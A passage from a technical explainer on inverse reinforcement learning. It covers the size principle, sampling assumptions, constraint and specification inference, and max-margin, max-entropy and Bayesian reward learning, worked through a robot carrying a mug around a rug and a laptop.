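Linguists call the same difficulty the subset problem. English speakers say "I gave the museum a painting" and "I gave a painting to the museum". They also say "I donated a painting to the museum", but most of them reject "I donated the museum a painting". A child who decides that all such verbs allow both orders has guessed too large a language, and every correct sentence the child hears will fit that guess. One proposed solution is to start from the narrowest grammar that fits and broaden it only when a new sentence requires it. Another is to treat the absence of a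 sentence as evidence. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) points out that learners can learn much more from positive examples if they assume something about where the examples came from.

### The size principle

If the person were happy with all twelve routes and picked among them at random, the chance that three trips in a row would avoid both the rug and the laptop would be only one in 64. A learner can treat this low probability as evidence against the "anything goes" hypothesis, even though no trip contradicts it. The strength of that evidence depends on how the examples were produced.

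Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, illustrates this with a scientist who wants to know which of twenty animals have some property. Either all twenty have it, or only the five mammals do. In one version, the scientist is shown an animal chosen at random from those with the property, and it is a lion. The chance of this was one in five if only mammals have the property and one in twenty if all the animals do, so the lion is evidence for the narrower hypothesis. In the other version, the scientist picks an animal at random from all twenty, gets a lion, and tests it. The test would have come out positive under either hypothesis, so it does not favour one over the other.

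Psychologists call it strong sampling when the examples are drawn from the set of acceptable things, and weak sampling when somebody chooses the examples without regard to that set and then checks whether each one is acceptable. When a person picks a route they like and walks it, that is strong sampling. If a robot proposes random routes and the person says yes or no, the sampling is weak, though the robot may also get some negative examples.

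Under strong sampling, if each acceptable item is equally likely and the choices are independent, a hypothesis $h$ that accepts $|h|$ items gives a set $X$ of $n$ examples the probability

$$P(X \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|^n}$$

as long as it accepts all of them, and zero otherwise. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (2000), calls this the size principle. Smaller hypotheses gain more support from examples that fit, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

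To apply it to the mug-carrier, suppose the learner starts out believing equally in the three hypotheses and then sees three demonstrations, all off the rug and clear of the laptop. The probabilities of the demonstrations are $1/12^3$ under "anything goes", $1/6^3$ under "off the rug" and $1/3^3$ under "off the rug and clear of the laptop". These are in the ratio

$$1 : 8 : 64$$

The scores add up to 73, so the narrowest hypothesis gets 64/73, or about 88 per cent. "Off the rug" gets 11 per cent and "anything goes" a little over 1 per cent. Under weak sampling, all three would have stayed at one third.

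The learner can judge a new route without choosing a single hypothesis, by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that accept the route. It would then give a route across the rug about a 1 per cent chance of being acceptable, and a route past the laptop but off the rug about 12 per cent.

Whether the size principle applies to a demonstrator depends on how the behaviour model treats ties. A learner that assumes perfect optimality can only check whether a hypothesis fits the demonstrations, as in weak sampling. Boltzmann rationality, which makes equally good routes equally likely, gives the size principle if $\beta$ is high enough that mistakes are rare, and a weaker version of it if they are common. With $\beta = 1$ and the rewards used earlier, someone who dislikes the rug crosses it on 18 per cent of trips. Three trips off the rug then favour "off the rug" over "anything goes"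 by a factor of about 4.4, compared with 8 for someone who never crosses it by mistake.

The result also depends on the initial beliefs. If the learner had initially thought "anything goes" was 64 times as likely as the narrowest hypothesis, three demonstrations would only have made the two equally likely. Initial beliefs are also necessary because there is nearly always a hypothesis narrower than any sensible one. If all three trips follow the same route along the window, then "only the route along the window" scores $12^3 = 1{,}728$, which is 27 times the score of "off the rug and clear of the laptop". A learner that considered all 4,096 rules equally likely would always favour the one that permits exactly what it has seen. Tenenbaum gives the example of the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, which fit "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" as well as they fit "powers of two". The first rule is narrower,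 but hardly anyone would think of it.

### Comparing the demonstrator with a random actor

Counting acceptable routes works in a room with twelve of them, but most tasks allow too many behaviours to list, and people sometimes fail at what they are trying to do. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2018) addresses both problems. Its hypotheses, called specifications, are yes-or-no rules about a whole trajectory, so they can refer to the order of events, for example "if you spill anything, fetch a cloth before going to the desk". An ordinary reward function can express this rule only if the state records the spill.

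The score for a specification $\varphi$ compares two numbers. One is $\bar\varphi$, the share of demonstrations that satisfy it. The other is $\tilde\varphi$, the chance that someone acting at random would satisfy it. With $n$ demonstrations, the score is

$$\exp\!\left( n \left[ \bar\varphi \ln\frac{\bar\varphi}{\tilde\varphi} + (1-\bar\varphi)\ln\frac{1-\bar\varphi}{1-\tilde\varphi} \right] \right)$$

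if the demonstrator does at least as well as the random actor, and zero otherwise. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Multiplied out, the score is simply a product with one factor per demonstration. Each demonstration that satisfies the specification contributes $\bar\varphi/\tilde\varphi$, and each one that violates it contributes $(1-\bar\varphi)/(1-\tilde\varphi)$.

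An actor that picks any of the twelve routes with equal probability always satisfies "anything goes", satisfies "off the rug" half the time, and satisfies "off the rug and clear of the laptop" a quarter of the time. The three demonstrations satisfy all three hypotheses, so each $\bar\varphi$ is 1. The scores are $1^3$, $2^3$ and $4^3$, again in the ratio 1 : 8 : 64.

On a fourth trip, the person stays off the rug but walks past the laptop. The plain size principle would then eliminate the narrowest hypothesis, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues allow for the possibility that the person tried to avoid the laptop and failed. Three of the four demonstrations satisfy the narrowest hypothesis, so each success contributes $0.75/0.25 = 3$ and the failure contributes $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$, for a product of 9. "Off the rug" gains another factor of 2 and reaches 16.

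| Hypothesis | Routes accepted | Random actor satisfies it | Score after three demonstrations | Score after a fourth, near the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything goes | 12 | always | 1 | 1 |
| Off the rug | 6 | half the time | 8 | 16 |
| Off the rug and clear of the laptop | 3 | a quarter of the time | 64 | 9 |

Starting from equal beliefs in each hypothesis, the learner now assigns 62 per cent to "off the rug" and 35 per cent to the narrowest hypothesis. It rightly favours the broader hypothesis, but one lapse is not enough to establish which is correct. A fifth trip past the laptop would change the scores to 1, 32 and about 4.

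The score would make no sense without the condition that the demonstrator must do at least as well as a random actor. None of the first three trips crossed the rug, so "always cross the rug" has $\bar\varphi = 0$ and $\tilde\varphi = 0.5$. The exponential formula alone would give it 8, the same as "off the rug", because the formula measures only the distance from random behavior, and never crossing the rug is as far from random as always crossing it.

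Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if several specifications are nested, each broader than the last, and the same demonstrations satisfy all of them, the narrowest scores highest. Their algorithm uses this result to speed up its search. It starts with the narrowest candidates and moves to broader ones. When a broader candidate accepts no additional demonstrations, the algorithm skips the slow calculation of how often a random actor would succeed.

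"Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations" (2018) tests a score that compares how often the demonstrations satisfy a specification with how often random actions would. In a small simulated grid with coloured tiles, a robot already had the task of reaching a yellow recharging tile while avoiding red lava. The algorithm had to infer from five demonstrations that, after stepping in blue water, the robot must also visit a brown drying tile before recharging. It chose among 930 candidate specifications, which combined the known task with extra rules about colours and their order. It found exactly the intended rule in about 95 seconds and had to compute the success rate of random actions for only 172 candidates. The experiment shows that the score can identify a rule about the order of events from a handful of examples, but it covers only one task, and the researchers made sure that the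 intended rule was among the candidates.

The random actor also makes the score sensitive to the length of the task. Someone who takes eight random steps across a room will rarely reach the desk, and even more rarely reach it without touching the rug. When $\tilde\varphi$ is one in a thousand, a single successful demonstration multiplies the score by a thousand. A demanding specification can therefore get the highest score after very few demonstrations, even if the person satisfied it by accident.

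A learner can limit its hypotheses by favouring specifications that are short to write down. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) does this for an infinite set of candidates, which cannot all be listed. But a short specification can still be too broad. "Anything goes" is as broad as possible, yet it is much shorter than a list of three permitted routes. A preference for short rules therefore conflicts with the size principle, which favours narrow ones, and the learner has to find a rule that is both reasonably short and reasonably narrow.

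The 2021 method finds candidates by guessing examples that nobody has provided. In its opening illustration, wind pushes an agent into the water, and the agent goes out of its way to visit the drying tile. This detour is surprising if the task is only to recharge and avoid lava. It becomes less surprising if the learner treats the direct path to the recharging tile as a negative example. The algorithm adds this guess to its list of examples, looks for a short rule that agrees with the list, and repeats.

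### Learning what is forbidden

Another line of research assumes that the learner already knows roughly what the person wants, such as a short walk to the desk, and only has to find out what is off limits. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. Their formula, which comes from maximum-entropy IRL, gives a permitted trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ the probability

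$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all the trajectories that the constraints $C$ leave open. Every trajectory that a constraint removes makes $Z(C)$ smaller and the remaining ones more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding any demonstration.

In the mug-carrier's room, all twelve routes have equal reward, so each has probability 1/12. If the learner forbids the rug, six routes remain, each with probability 1/6. If it also forbids passing close to the laptop, three remain, each with probability 1/3. This is the size principle again. When rewards differ, the increase also depends on which routes are forbidden. Forbidding a route the person would otherwise have been likely to take raises the remaining probabilities more than forbidding a pointless detour.

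Without further limits, the method produces hypotheses that are too narrow rather than too broad. Scobee and Sastry note that if the learner may forbid any combination of state and action, the best solution is always to forbid everything that does not appear in the demonstrations. To prevent this, they suggest that the designer supply a list of plausible constraints or penalise constraints for their size. They themselves add one simple constraint at a time, such as a single forbidden position or action, and stop when the next one would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour.

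Deciding when to stop adding constraints takes judgement. In a simulated nine-by-nine grid, a lower stopping threshold led to more false positives, which are constraints that the real environment did not have, while more demonstrations led to fewer. With under ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the inferred constraints were false even though the predicted behaviour closely matched the observed behaviour, so a good fit did not guarantee that the constraints were right.

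In the same grid, the method missed a true constraint that forbade moving diagonally up and to the left, away from the goal. Hardly anyone would have taken that step anyway, so its absence from 100 demonstrations was not surprising. An action's absence is evidence that it is forbidden only if we would otherwise have expected to see it.

Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward from walks without the obstacle, then looked for constraints that explained the new walks. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle of the space, but it also marked three empty positions as forbidden. Unlike the specification score, this method requires every demonstration to respect a constraint, so one careless step on the rug would prevent it from learning that the rug is off limits.

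In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) derive negative examples from positive ones. They assume that the learner knows exactly how good each route is for the person, apart from any rules, and that the person always takes the best permitted route. If a better route exists and the person didn't take it, that route must break some rule. Suppose fewer steps are better, and the person takes eight steps to go around the rug when crossing it would take six. The learner can conclude that something about the shorter route is unacceptable. "Anything goes" is then false, even though no demonstration contradicts it directly.

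Chou and colleagues measured how much this helps in a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstrations, there were $2^{25}$ possible forbidden areas, or about 34 million. After four demonstrations, 256 remained if the learner only used the fact that the demonstrated squares were safe. If it also used the fact that the demonstrator had avoided shorter paths, 3 remained. No further demonstration could have separated those three, because they differed only in two squares, and no task had a shortcut that passed through just one of them.

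Even when the assumptions hold, a rejected shortcut shows only that at least one position along it is forbidden, not which one. If the six-step route crosses the rug and also passes the laptop, the learner can't tell which the person objects to. In the original room, all twelve routes are equally easy, so the person never rejects an easier one and the method gives no information about the rug or the laptop. The size principle still works there because it relies on the variety of the person's choices and doesn't require them to reject an easier route.

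People don't always find the lowest-cost route, so Chou and colleagues relax the assumption that they do. In an experiment with human drivers in a simulator, the researchers treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90 per cent of the cost of the driver's path. They treated paths with only slightly lower costs than the driver's as weaker evidence.

The algorithm can also report only the positions that are forbidden under every remaining hypothesis. This avoids marking permitted positions as forbidden, but a robot that treats everything else as permitted has adopted a very broad hypothesis. A cautious robot would instead enter only positions that every remaining hypothesis permits, which is the idea behind conservative concepts.

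### When the person acts from habit

Suppose the mug-carrier does not care about the laptop and would be happy with any of the six routes off the rug, but habitually takes three that happen to avoid the laptop too. The true hypothesis is "off the rug", but each trip doubles the score of "off the rug and clear of the laptop" relative to it. The narrower hypothesis is ahead by 8 to 1 after three trips and by 1,024 to 1 after ten, so more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

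The specification score has the same fault, because it counts every habitual trip as a separate success at avoiding the laptop. Constraint inference would forbid the area around the laptop for the same reason. All of these calculations assume that each trip is an independent choice among the acceptable routes, but a habitual route is chosen once and then repeated.

Navarro and colleagues describe a similar case. Someone who wants to know how strong beer is tries two glasses of Victoria Bitter, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all at about 4.5 per cent alcohol. If these were four random draws from all the world's beers, the drinker could reasonably conclude that beer is always between 4 and 5 per cent. But the second Victoria Bitter gives no new information, and all three brands are Australian and often sold in the same places, so a careful drinker would not be surprised by a Belgian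 beer at 8.5 per cent.

They propose a compromise in which each example is informative with probability $\theta$ and otherwise tells the learner nothing about the size of the set. If there are $N$ possible items in all, a hypothesis that accepts an example gives it the probability

$$(1-\theta)\frac{1}{N} + \theta\,\frac{1}{|h|}$$

Setting $\theta = 1$ gives strong sampling, and $\theta = 0$ gives weak sampling. For the mug-carrier, $N$ is 12. If $\theta$ is 0.2, the narrowest hypothesis has a probability of 60 per cent after three demonstrations, instead of 88, and reaches 89 per cent only after eight. This delays the mistake about the laptop but doesn't prevent it. Navarro and colleagues show that with enough examples, a learner with any $\theta$ above zero reaches the same conclusion as it would under strong sampling.

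A learner could instead count each distinct route once, however often the person repeats it. A hundred trips along the same three routes would then count as three examples, and the learner's confidence would stay at 88 per cent. That is still too high if one habit explains all three routes.

If the learner narrows its hypothesis when it shouldn't, the harm is often small. The robot will needlessly keep mugs away from the laptop, which matters only when the other routes are blocked. If the learner fails to narrow its hypothesis when it should, the robot may spill coffee into the laptop.

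### Whether people follow the size principle

Tenenbaum proposed the size principle as an account of how people learn, and tested it. Eight people saw one or more numbers that a hidden rule accepted, and rated how likely the rule was to accept each of 30 other numbers. When they saw only 60, they rated similar numbers, such as 50 or 63, only slightly higher than the rest. When they saw 60, 80, 10 and 30, they became nearly certain that the rule was "multiples of ten". "Multiples of five" and "even numbers" fit these examples too. But there are 20 multiples of five up to 100 and only 10 multiples of ten, so under the size principle the four examples favour the narrower rule by $2^4$, or 16 to 1. They favour it over "even numbers", of which there are 50, by 625 to 1.

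Tenenbaum compared these ratings with three models. The full model, which uses the size principle and averages over all the hypotheses that still fit, accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. A model without the size principle accounted for 74 per cent. A model that always chose the narrowest rule accounted for 47 per cent, because it generalised far too little after a single example, or when the examples were close together but fitted no simple rule, like 16, 23, 19 and 20. People moved towards the narrowest hypothesis gradually, as the evidence built up.

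Other experiments have at least found an effect in the same direction. *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven earlier studies in which people who saw more examples of one category generally became less willing to extend it to unusual new items. The effect reverses when people see examples of two competing categories and have to choose between them, so that more examples of one category make people more willing to put a doubtful item in it. A mug-carrier's demonstrations belong to the one-category case, because the carrier doesn't also demonstrate the routes they dislike.

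Fernbach found much weaker support. In this experiment, 41 students compared two arguments that raccoons have some biological property. One cited a single animal, such as a lion, and the other cited three similar animals, such as a lion, a tiger and a house cat. By the size principle, citing three cats should weaken the case for raccoons, because it suggests that only cats have the property. One group read that the facts came from random pages in the section of a book listing animals with the property, which is strong sampling. This group still preferred the three-animal argument 43 per cent of the time, and the one-animal argument only 30 per cent. The group told about weak sampling preferred the three-animal argument 73 per cent of the time. The students therefore took account of how the examples arose, but most still did not reason as the principle requires.

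Navarro and colleagues looked at individuals instead of averages. In their first experiment, 22 students judged questions such as which temperatures a bacterium could survive, given a few temperatures at which it had survived. As the number of examples grew, their estimates for temperatures outside the observed range fell by an average of only 2.3 percentage points, and by 3 points in a second experiment with 20 people. Some participants behaved as if they assumed strong sampling, and some did not narrow their generalizations at all. Most were in between, with a low but positive $\theta$.

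The second experiment also varied the story behind the examples. Some participants read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit, which implies strong sampling, and others that they had gathered the fruit more or less at random. This made no difference to their answers, and Navarro and colleagues suspect that the hint was too subtle. By contrast, *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (2019), by Hendrickson and colleagues, reports that people's conclusions about categories are highly sensitive to what they believe about the sampling. A person who demonstrates a task to a robot usually gives no hint about whether they chose their routes with care or out of habit, so the designer has to choose a value of $\theta$.

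## How learning algorithms choose among the rewards that fit

An algorithm that returns a single reward function needs a rule for choosing it from the feasible set. Ng and Russell's optimality condition does not provide that rule, since even the zero reward satisfies it.

### The largest margin

Ng and Russell's own answer was to prefer rewards that set the demonstrator's actions clearly apart from the alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the two parts of their objective. One favours a large gap between the value of the demonstrator's action and the value of the next best action. The other favours small rewards, in the hope of a simple reward function. In the notation of the optimality condition, the algorithm maximises

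$$\sum_i \min_{a \ne a_1}\big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;-\; \lambda \sum_i |R_i|$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly it prefers small rewards, and every reward has to stay within a fixed range.

In the unending version of the walk from door to hall to desk, the only alternative is to stand still, and the gaps add up to $1.9\,R_{\text{desk}} - 0.9\,R_{\text{hall}} - R_{\text{door}}$. Suppose that rewards must lie between −1 and 1. The best rewards then depend on $\lambda$, which the demonstrations do not determine. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the best rewards for door, hall and desk are −1, −1 and 1, which describe someone who dislikes the door and hall as much as they like the desk. At $\lambda = 1.5$, they are 0, 0 and 1, a sensible summary of the walk. At $\lambda = 2$, the preference for small rewards outweighs any gap, and the best reward is again zero everywhere.

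Abbeel and Ng used the margin differently, in a loop that needs only recorded trajectories. The learner measures the demonstrator's average total for each feature and starts a list of policies with an arbitrary one. It then finds the feature weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy on the list by the largest margin, with the overall size of the weights limited. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. Zero weights always give a margin of zero, so the learner doesn't choose them while other weights give a positive margin. By the time no weights do better than zero, some mixture of the policies on the list nearly matches the demonstrator, and the loop stops. The last set of weights hardly distinguishes the demonstrator from the learner, so the useful output is the policies rather than the reward.

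Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich proposed in 2006, turns the same idea into a single optimisation problem. For one demonstrated trajectory $\xi_D$, a simplified form of the problem in Oh's slides is

$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\zeta \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot f(\xi_D) + \zeta \;\ge\; w\cdot f(\xi) + \ell(\xi)\ \text{ for every } \xi$$

Here $f(\xi)$ lists the feature totals of a trajectory, and $w$ is the list of weights. The loss $\ell(\xi)$ measures how much a trajectory differs from the demonstrated one, so the demonstrated trajectory must outscore less similar ones by a larger margin. The slack $\zeta$ allows it to fall short of this margin, with a penalty set by $C$. A real room has too many trajectories to list, but the slides show how to replace the list with one inequality for each state and action.

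The loss term prevents the zero reward from being optimal. Without it, zero weights and zero slack would satisfy every constraint and give an objective of zero, the lowest possible value. The loss term makes zero weights require enough slack to cover the largest loss, and a small move towards any reward that scores the demonstrated behaviour above all the alternatives then lowers the objective.

Among the other broad hypotheses, maximising the margin selects the narrowest one that the features can express. Suppose three of the six rug routes also pass close to the laptop, the learner has one feature for the rug and one for the laptop, and all recorded trips avoid both. If only the rug carries a penalty, the routes past the laptop tie with the demonstrated ones, so the margin is zero. For weights of a given size, penalising the rug and the laptop equally gives the largest margin. The learner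 chooses these weights whether it has seen one trip or a hundred, because the margin doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. If the person doesn't care about the laptop, the learner is wrong from the first trip and cannot represent uncertainty.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* raises another objection, which is that the method does badly when no single policy is much better than the rest, as often happens with noisy data. If the mug-carrier crossed the rug on one of twenty trips, no reward function can make all twenty trips better than their alternatives, and the result depends on how heavily the method penalizes slack.

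### Matching averages and assuming nothing more

The alternative, published in 2008, keeps Abbeel and Ng's idea that the learner should match the demonstrator's average feature totals. But many kinds of behaviour have the same averages. Suppose the person crosses the rug on one trip in twenty and passes close to the laptop on two. A robot could match this by taking one particular rug route every twentieth time, or by varying its route on every trip. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread one that has the right averages. The result is the formula that Scobee and Sastry used to infer constraints, with the reward written as a weighted sum of features

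$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot f(\xi)}}{Z(w)}$$

where $Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories. This is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole trajectories, with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights.

To find the weights, the learner starts with any values and calculates how often the formula predicts each feature will occur. It raises the weight of features that occur more often in the demonstrations than predicted, lowers the weight of those that occur less often, and repeats until the predicted and demonstrated averages match. When each action has only one possible outcome, the problem is convex, so the learner can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

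With three routes in each combination of rug and laptop, the learner fits those twenty trips with a rug penalty of $\ln 19$ (about 2.9), which predicts crossings on 5 per cent of trips, and a laptop penalty of $\ln 9$ (about 2.2), which predicts close passes on 10 per cent. Zero weights would predict each on half of all trips. The method therefore returns the zero reward only for a demonstrator whose averages match those of someone picking routes at random.

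The learner has more trouble with a demonstrator who never crosses the rug. No finite penalty brings the predicted frequency of crossings down to exactly zero, so the learner keeps raising the penalty until training stops. This happens after three trips without a crossing, or even after one. In practice, the designer has to stop training early or add a term that discourages large weights, and either choice determines how strongly a few demonstrations count.

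If the person's true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, two policies with equal average feature totals earn the same reward on average, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of nearly expert performance therefore still holds. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and the resulting model recommended routes that used some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic.

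### A prior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), avoid choosing a single reward at first. They begin with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward function before any demonstrations, and update it with the Boltzmann model. In the fuller notation of Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the posterior probability of a reward function $R$ is

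$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{t} \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s_t,a_t;R)\big)}{\sum_{a}\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s_t,a;R)\big)}$$

where the product runs over all the recorded steps.

The prior is the natural means of excluding the zero reward, but the usual priors don't exclude it. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known in advance, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior for environments in which most states have negligible rewards. The Gaussian and Laplacian priors peak at zero, so they make the zero reward the most probable reward function before the data arrive. For tasks with a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours rewards at the high and low ends of the range. For adventure games, in which an agent collects treasure and avoids traps, they built a prior that gives similar rewards to similar situations. For example, once the agent has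 the treasure, two situations that differ only in whether a door is locked should usually have similar rewards.

The Laplacian prior connects this approach with the margin. Ramachandran and Amir prove that if the demonstrator is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. The parameter $\lambda$ corresponds to how firmly the learner believes in advance that rewards are close to zero. Choi and Kim extend the result to several other methods, including maximum entropy, which corresponds to a uniform prior. Another is maximum margin planning without the loss function, which combines a Gaussian prior with a measure of fit that compares the demonstrator's return with the best possible return. The zero reward fits perfectly by that measure and is also at the peak of the prior, so it is the most probable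 answer.

### The soft size principle

In Bayesian IRL with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the denominator of the likelihood penalizes broad hypotheses. It sums over all the options the person could have chosen, so each additional option that a hypothesis makes attractive increases the denominator and lowers the probability of the choice the person made.

For the mug-carrier, we can again treat each trip as one choice among twelve routes. Suppose that a hypothesis $h$ makes each route it accepts worth 2 and every other route worth 0. If $|h|$ is the number of accepted routes, a trip along one of them has the probability

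$$\frac{e^{2\beta}}{|h|\,e^{2\beta} + (12 - |h|)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the demonstrated route has a probability of 0.083 under "anything goes", 0.147 under "off the rug" and 0.237 under "off the rug and clear of the laptop". After three such trips, the hypotheses' scores are in the ratio 1 : 5.5 : 23. The zero reward also gives every route a probability of 0.083, so it scores the same as "anything goes".

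This is a softer version of the size principle, which gave 1 : 8 : 64. It is softer because a person who makes mistakes might also have taken an acceptable route by luck. The more reliable the person, the closer the scores come to the original principle:

| Behaviour model | Anything goes | Off the rug | Off the rug and clear of the laptop | Probability of the narrowest, from equal beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
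| Perfectly optimal, ties broken arbitrarily | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Boltzmann-rational, $\beta = 0.25$ | 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 49% |
| Boltzmann-rational, $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 5.5 | 23 | 78% |
| Boltzmann-rational, $\beta = 3$ | 1 | 7.9 | 63 | 88% |
| Perfectly optimal, ties broken at random | 1 | 8 | 64 | 88% |

In the first row, the scores stay level because the learner can only check whether each hypothesis fits. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model therefore gets some protection against broad hypotheses, even though no one designed it to, but it also has the model's weakness to habit.

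The protection disappears if the designer leaves out the denominator. Ramachandran and Amir leave it out in their proof that their algorithm runs quickly, treating it as a constant although it depends on the reward. The three hypotheses would then all score $e^6$. A reward function that gives every state the maximum reward would score at least as high as any other, because it makes the value of every recorded action as large as possible, so software that copied this shortcut would favour a constant reward.

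The size of the effect also depends on how the designer counts the alternatives. *LESS is More* (2020) describes a person with two equally good paths, one to the left and one to the right. The Boltzmann model predicts that they go right half the time. If we add two more paths on the right that are almost the same as the first, it predicts that they go right three times out of four, although their real options have barely changed. Suppose the learner's map splits each of the three routes that pass the laptop but avoid the rug into ten near-copies. After the same three trips, the score of "off the rug" relative to "anything goes" falls from 5.5 to 1.5, while that of the narrowest hypothesis rises from 23 to about 120.

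### From a posterior to one reward

Ramachandran and Amir prove that a robot minimizes its expected loss by averaging the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and following the best policy for that average. This works because the return of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. With the probabilities for $\beta = 1$, the average reward is 2 for the three routes that avoid both rug and laptop, 0.44 for those that pass the laptop but avoid the rug, and 0.07 for those that cross the rug. "Anything goes" adds the same amount to all twelve routes, so it can't change which is best, and including a constant reward like this in the average is much less dangerous than having the robot pursue it alone.

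Computing the posterior average of the reward functions exactly is too hard, so an algorithm called PolicyWalk approximates it by sampling. It starts at a random reward function and finds its optimal policy. At each step it picks a neighbouring reward function at random, checks whether the current policy is still optimal there, and updates the policy if not, which usually takes little computation. If the neighbour is more probable than the current reward function, the algorithm moves to it. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's probability divided by the current one's. The average of the reward functions it passes through approximates the posterior average. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes each step faster by sampling action values and working out the rewards from them, which takes much less computation than working out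 values from rewards. This made it the first method of its kind to work in continuous spaces.

Choi and Kim (2011) object to using the posterior average because it includes reward functions that contradict the demonstrations. Their example is a row of five states with rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between them. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The demonstrator always tries to go right. Yet the best policy for the average reward function chooses to stay when at the left end, even with a prior centred on the true rewards. The single most probable reward function gives the correct policy. The theorem about expected loss still holds, because a choice that is best on average over many possible people can be wrong for a particular one. But a robot that uses the average can end up with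 a reward function outside the feasible set even though its demonstrator was optimal.

Choi and Kim also compared the methods in simulated grids, using ten recorded trajectories of 50 steps each. In the smallest problem, with 576 positions and 36 feature weights, the policy from the posterior average fell short of the expert's value by 2.21, and the policy from the most probable reward fell short by 0.16. The shortfall was 0.33 for maximum entropy and 10.74 for maximum margin planning, which they attribute to the small amount of data. Yet maximum margin planning's weights were only 0.85 away from the true ones, while maximum entropy's were 6.05 away. Given how Choi and Kim generated the true weights, setting every weight to zero would have given an average distance of only about 1.9. By that measure, a reward of zero everywhere is better than a reward function that produces nearly expert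 behaviour. Arora and Doshi accordingly recommend judging a learned reward by the value of the policy it leads to.

### Rewards that cling to the demonstrations

With a few features for rugs and laptops, maximum entropy can only learn rules about rugs and laptops. With a neural network that can give each position in the room its own reward, the method can make the demonstrations probable by giving high rewards to the exact places the person visited and low rewards everywhere else. This reward is too narrow, the opposite failure to the zero reward. Scobee and Sastry ran into the same problem when they allowed a learner to forbid anything it had not seen.

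*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang et al., 2023) showed this in a small navigation task. Four demonstrations of five steps each approached a goal at the centre of a plane from different directions, forming an X. Adversarial IRL, a popular maximum-entropy method, learned high rewards along the X and low rewards elsewhere. These rewards barely indicated which way a robot should go if it started between the arms of the X.

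Their own method evaluates a reward function by the behaviour it produces. An inner loop uses reinforcement learning to improve a policy under the current reward. An outer loop compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's and adjusts the reward so that the next policy update brings them closer. The zero reward fails because a policy trained on it never moves towards the demonstrations. A reward confined to the demonstrated path also does badly, because the policy leaves the path during training and the reward must guide it there too. In the navigation task, the learned reward was a smooth bowl centred on the goal.

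Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting points that the demonstrations had not covered. The final squared distance from the goal averaged 0.04 with their reward and between 0.36 and 1.60 with four maximum-entropy methods. The exact ranking means little, because each method had only three training runs and the errors were large (0.53 ± 0.78 for adversarial IRL). When they gave adversarial IRL three times as much training, the distance fell to 0.08. Its reward had already been highest close to the right place, but the robot needed far longer to find that place. In a version with an obstacle, their method did only slightly better than exact maximum entropy (0.79 ± 0.65 against 0.83 ± 0.01).

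The results for a simulated robot arm are more convincing. In 100 demonstrations, the arm reached for targets inside a cube with sides of 20 centimetres. BC-IRL and adversarial IRL both succeeded on at least 96 per cent of attempts inside this cube. When the targets could lie in a cube with sides of 55 centimetres, the success rate was 76 per cent for BC-IRL, 34 per cent for adversarial IRL and 35 per cent for behavioural cloning, which learns no reward. The main argument for inferring a reward is that it carries over to new conditions better than copied actions do, but adversarial IRL's reward was tied too closely to the demonstrations to give that advantage here.

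### Several imperfect demonstrators

All these rules assume that the demonstrators are fairly good, or at least that their mistakes are rare and random. Kim and colleagues prove that when this assumption fails, a maximum-entropy learner with fixed noise levels can go badly wrong. Suppose one person nearly always picks the better of two options and many others always pick the worse one. If there are enough of these others, the learner infers that the worse option is better, even when given the identity of the most reliable person.

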